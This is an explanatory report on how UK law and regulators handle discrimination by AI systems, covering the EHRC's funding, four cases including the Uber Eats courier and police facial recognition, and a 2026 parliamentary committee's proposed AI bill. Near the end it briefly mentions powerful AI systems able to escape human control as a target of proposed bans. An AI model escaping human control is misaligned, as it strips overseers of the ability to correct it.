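In its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for expanding the use of AI in Britain, the government promised to discuss regulators' future capacity needs with them before the 2025 spending review, which set departments' budgets. In July 2025 a minister, Feryal Clark, said that departments were "working proactively with regulators" on their AI needs (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Stephenson said that for the EHRC the promised conversation "did not happen". The government's case is weakest here, because a shortage of money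 might explain refusing a request for funds but not failing to hold a discussion that would have cost almost nothing.

The EHRC had also made funding harder to discuss by not saying how much it needed, and it still had not named a sum when Stephenson gave evidence. The committee's chair, Lord Alton, asked her to write with details of what more the EHRC could do on AI and what it would cost. She agreed, but any estimate the EHRC has since produced is hard to find.

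## Safeguards against discrimination: is existing law enough?

A larger budget would help the EHRC only if it had adequate laws to enforce. Ministers thought existing law broadly covered AI and saw no urgent need to add to it. The EHRC largely agreed that equality law covered AI, but said it lacked the capacity to enforce that law. Campaign groups such as Public Law Project had wanted a new law and a specialist regulator since 2023, and in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed with them.

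### The government's view

In its February 2024 reply, the UK government kept the five principles but gave them no legal force. It published guidance to help regulators apply the principles, but placed no duty on regulators to have regard to them. The government accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory rules on AI, but argued that acting too early could sacrifice the benefits of AI and make it harder to adapt to new risks. It said it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

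The reply's executive summary lists discrimination among "the key issues of today", but contains nothing on human rights or redress, two of the EHRC's main concerns. The government did make a case for binding rules, but these would apply to the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems. They would do little for a woman whose job application was marked down by a small, specialised recruitment tool. In its April 2024 update the EHRC repeated its 2023 complaint about the principles, as Smulian reported.

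Labour came to power that July and promised a similarly narrow law, aimed at "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". More than two years later it had not produced a bill, as Rijo (2026) noted in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*. An expert witness said in October 2025 that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

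On 25 February 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the reliance on existing law before the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He said that the law does not distinguish between AI and older statistical methods, so an organisation is equally liable for both. His department had told the committee in writing that organisations using AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs".

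This is correct as a statement of equality law, but it mostly concerns what happens after the harm. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which conditions a system must meet before anyone can use it. Narayan had no single answer, and said that in most fields regulators check compliance after release. His main exception was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for decisions made entirely by machine. People must be told about such a decision, and can contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Chakrabarti objected that the Act had removed most of the earlier restrictions on these decisions, except where they use the most sensitive data. When Lord Murray, a Conservative peer, asked how the safeguards were monitored in practice, Narayan offered to write to the committee.

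Narayan was less convincing on gaps in the law. Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked him whether the government had completed the review of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. He had not seen a single review of that kind. The government had found one gap, that the Online Safety Act did not cover some AI chatbots, and had sought powers to close it. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps. The white paper had promised a central team to do this work, but three years later ministers were defending existing law without having checked it systematically.

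Narayan pointed to the civil courts, employment law, complaints to the ICO and the online safety rules as routes to redress. He admitted that some work much better than others. He also worried that automation would help offenders faster than it helped the regulators pursuing them.

### The EHRC's view

Mary-Ann Stephenson, the EHRC's chair, had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights three weeks earlier that bias was "less about powers", particularly under the Equality Act, "and more about capacity" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 4 February 2026). She did not make the same claim about human rights, where the EHRC's powers are weaker.

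She was cautious about a single AI regulator. She called it "a live debate" and pointed out that AI ranges from specific tools, such as live facial recognition, to general-purpose models. She said the government should first make sure that existing regulators had enough funding, including for joint work, and then deal with the gaps. Healthcare, for example, was well regulated, and the EHRC could work with the regulators there, but social security might need "some additional regulation or support".

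Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which do a great deal of good but can also do a great deal of damage, and argued that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. She established that none of the three regulators at the hearing could refuse approval to a new AI product. Organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto.

Ofcom's Andrew Breeze thought the answer depended on whether AI was more like electricity, which governments regulate mainly through its uses, or more like a drug. If a coordinating body were created, he wanted it to leave matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom. At least 13 regulators already had some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

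The EHRC has an interest in this argument because a new regulator would compete with it for money and influence, but its order of priorities is still sensible. A new body would need a law, a budget and staff before it could help anyone, while the EHRC can already take an employer to court. However, more money would not give the EHRC the power to stop a product before release. How much this limit matters depends on what has gone wrong so far.

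### The Uber Eats courier

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, lost access to the Uber Eats app in 2021 after its facial recognition check failed to match his selfies to his picture. The EHRC and his union funded his race discrimination claim, which is probably the one the EHRC described in 2022 as a taxi driver's. Uber settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum.

Stephenson told the committee that the technology was worse at recognising Black faces. The courier had great difficulty finding out how to get the problem fixed other than by going to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support.

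The Equality Act covered this case reasonably well. If everyone must pass a check to work, and the check fails Black workers more often, the company has to justify it. But Manjang lacked money and somebody at the company who could correct the mistake. His case therefore supports both the EHRC's claim that capacity is the main problem and its 2023 complaint about redress.

But funding claims one at a time is a slow way to regulate. Manjang waited more than two years, and because the case settled, no tribunal decided how accurate such a check has to be. Other delivery companies can learn from the case that they could be sued, but not what the law requires of their software. With more money, the EHRC could support more claims, but it could not make a claimant refuse a good settlement offer to set a precedent.

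### HMRC's child benefit checks

HMRC's system was wrong in 63% of the child benefit cases that Stephenson described. The Irish land border may explain some of the errors, and others involved claimants who had never taken their flight.

By her account, the travel records and HMRC's inferences from them were at fault, so an unbiased algorithm would have made the same mistake with the same data.

This was less clearly discrimination in the legal sense. Living near a border is not a protected characteristic, although a claimant might be able to show that the errors disproportionately affected people of a particular national origin. The EHRC's equality remit also covers only Great Britain, so it was not the equality regulator for families in Northern Ireland. Data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, seems a better fit.

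HMRC therefore had relevant legal duties, but it seems that nobody checked the data before the system affected people's payments. More money might have helped the EHRC to examine the system, but the case also supports Stephenson's suggestion that social security needs more regulation.

Lord Murray raised a related case with Narayan. In 2024 an algorithm the Department for Work and Pensions used to find possible benefit fraud turned out to produce discriminatory outcomes. He said the government had learned of this through challenges by campaign groups. Narayan replied that the equality duty already applied and that departments needed to enforce their standards properly. This is true, but the duty is a weak safeguard if it works only when campaign groups investigate.

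### The police database

In November 2025 a Home Office report examined the facial recognition algorithm used on the police national database. Stephenson said the report found false positive rates of up to 9.9% for Black women. Rates were higher for Black people than for others, and higher for women than for men.

A false positive is a match with the wrong person. Suppose officers search for 1,000 Black women whose pictures are not in the database. At the highest false positive rate, about 99 searches would still produce a match, and each match could put an innocent person under suspicion. Officers can reject a bad match, but they may be inclined to trust the software.

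The Public Sector Equality Duty already required the police to consider whether their software might discriminate. In 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The ruling concerned a different system, but it clearly implied that the police should check their other software for bias too.

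Enforcement was the main weakness. The EHRC could assess how police forces met the public sector equality duty, and police facial recognition was among its priorities in both 2023–24 and 2024–25. Limited funding probably explains part of the delay in enforcement, because testing an algorithm requires specialists. A new law could help by requiring software to be tested before the police use it, rather than relying on the EHRC to act later.

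### The Metropolitan Police

A member of the public and the director of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, sought judicial review of the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition in public places. The court allowed the EHRC to intervene, which let it make legal arguments without being a party. The consultancy Handley Gill reported in written evidence to Parliament that the EHRC considered the force's policy incompatible with several Convention rights, including the right to private life. Handley Gill added that no regulator had taken public action against the force over the technology.

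The EHRC joined a case that others had started, though it could have sought judicial review itself. Joining an existing case is an inexpensive way to influence the law and a reasonable one for a small regulator, but it meant that the EHRC depended on an individual and a campaign group to bring the challenge.

Whatever the result, this case is the best support for those who want new law. Stephenson said that police first used live facial recognition in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it. For about ten years, forces had relied on general laws and their own policies to decide whom to look for and where. Courts can rule on whether those policies are lawful, but they are poorly placed to write better ones.

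Stephenson said the Metropolitan Police had used the technology much more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. People in those areas would go through more checks even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. She described the choice of where to use it as a policy decision separate from the AI, and a law that only set accuracy standards would not address that choice.

### The Joint Committee's view

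In all four cases, the organisation was already using the technology on the public when the problem became known. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made this a central criticism of existing law in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026). It said that UK laws apply to AI mainly at the point of use, and that regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has no statutory power, and developers deal with it voluntarily.

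The committee published its report on 14 September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The report focused on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. It found the risks were particularly acute for groups who already face disadvantage, such as Black and minority ethnic people. Its examples included prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects them.

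The Joint Committee on Human Rights also thought that the law put responsibility on the wrong companies. Large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations often have less power and money and are worse placed to spot a fault. A small employer that buys a biased recruitment tool may be unable to inspect it, but is still liable to the applicants it rejects. Narayan's assurance that users of AI remain accountable does not answer this point, because the users' liability is part of what the committee objected to.

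The report contains 20 formal recommendations, which Rijo describes in some detail. The main one is an AI bill that would give full effect to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a human rights treaty the UK has signed but not ratified. The bill would:

- place heavier obligations on riskier systems, and lighter ones on uses such as shopping;
- ban some practices, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions, with the exact list to follow a public consultation;
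- require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
- require developers and users to look for and prevent such risks, according to their role;
- oblige organisations to say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and to explain what they use it for.

The committee also wanted stronger rules on automated decisions. It said a person can be part of the process without being meaningfully involved. This matters for the police database, where an officer who accepts nearly every match offers little protection.

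The treaty may change less than the committee hoped, so most of the new protection would have to come from the bill. Stephenson understood the treaty to bring together existing human rights standards without adding regulatory powers, and the ICO said it would not materially change the ICO's powers. Narayan saw no significant obstacle to implementing it, but said it was still an open question whether this would mean wider obligations on private companies.

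Prior approval would probably have made the most difference to the two police cases. A duty on Uber Eats to test its check on a range of faces might have spared Manjang a lawsuit. An AI law might not apply to the HMRC system, which might not count as AI if it simply matched travel records against benefit claims. Narayan could not remember whether the benefit fraud algorithm was an AI model or a simpler statistical one. The Equality Act applies whether or not a system counts as AI, which is an advantage of existing law and a good reason to add to it rather than replace it.

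The committee's proposed bans go well beyond discrimination. They would cover very powerful AI systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to escape human control. These bans will be far more contentious than a rule on testing recruitment software, so a government that wanted to act quickly on equality could legislate for the two separately.

The committee differed most clearly from the EHRC over the regulator. It wanted a single, independent AI body, set up by law, to monitor harms, write codes of practice, punish wrongdoing and be the central point of contact for people with concerns about AI. Having a central contact would partly answer Stephenson's question about the courier, "who do I go to to get it resolved?"

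The new regulator would not by itself pay for a discrimination claim. The EHRC would presumably keep its role under the Equality Act, so the two bodies would need to agree which of them should act on a biased hiring system. If ministers paid for the new regulator by continuing to restrict the budgets of existing ones, people might find it easier to complain but no easier to win. The two proposals are compatible only if the government funds both.

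The government had until 14 November 2026, two months, to respond, but had not published a response by 1 December. A new prime minister had taken office in July and DSIT's work had moved to another department, which may explain some of the delay. But Narayan, who had heard the committee's questions in person, was still the minister responsible for AI and now attended Cabinet.
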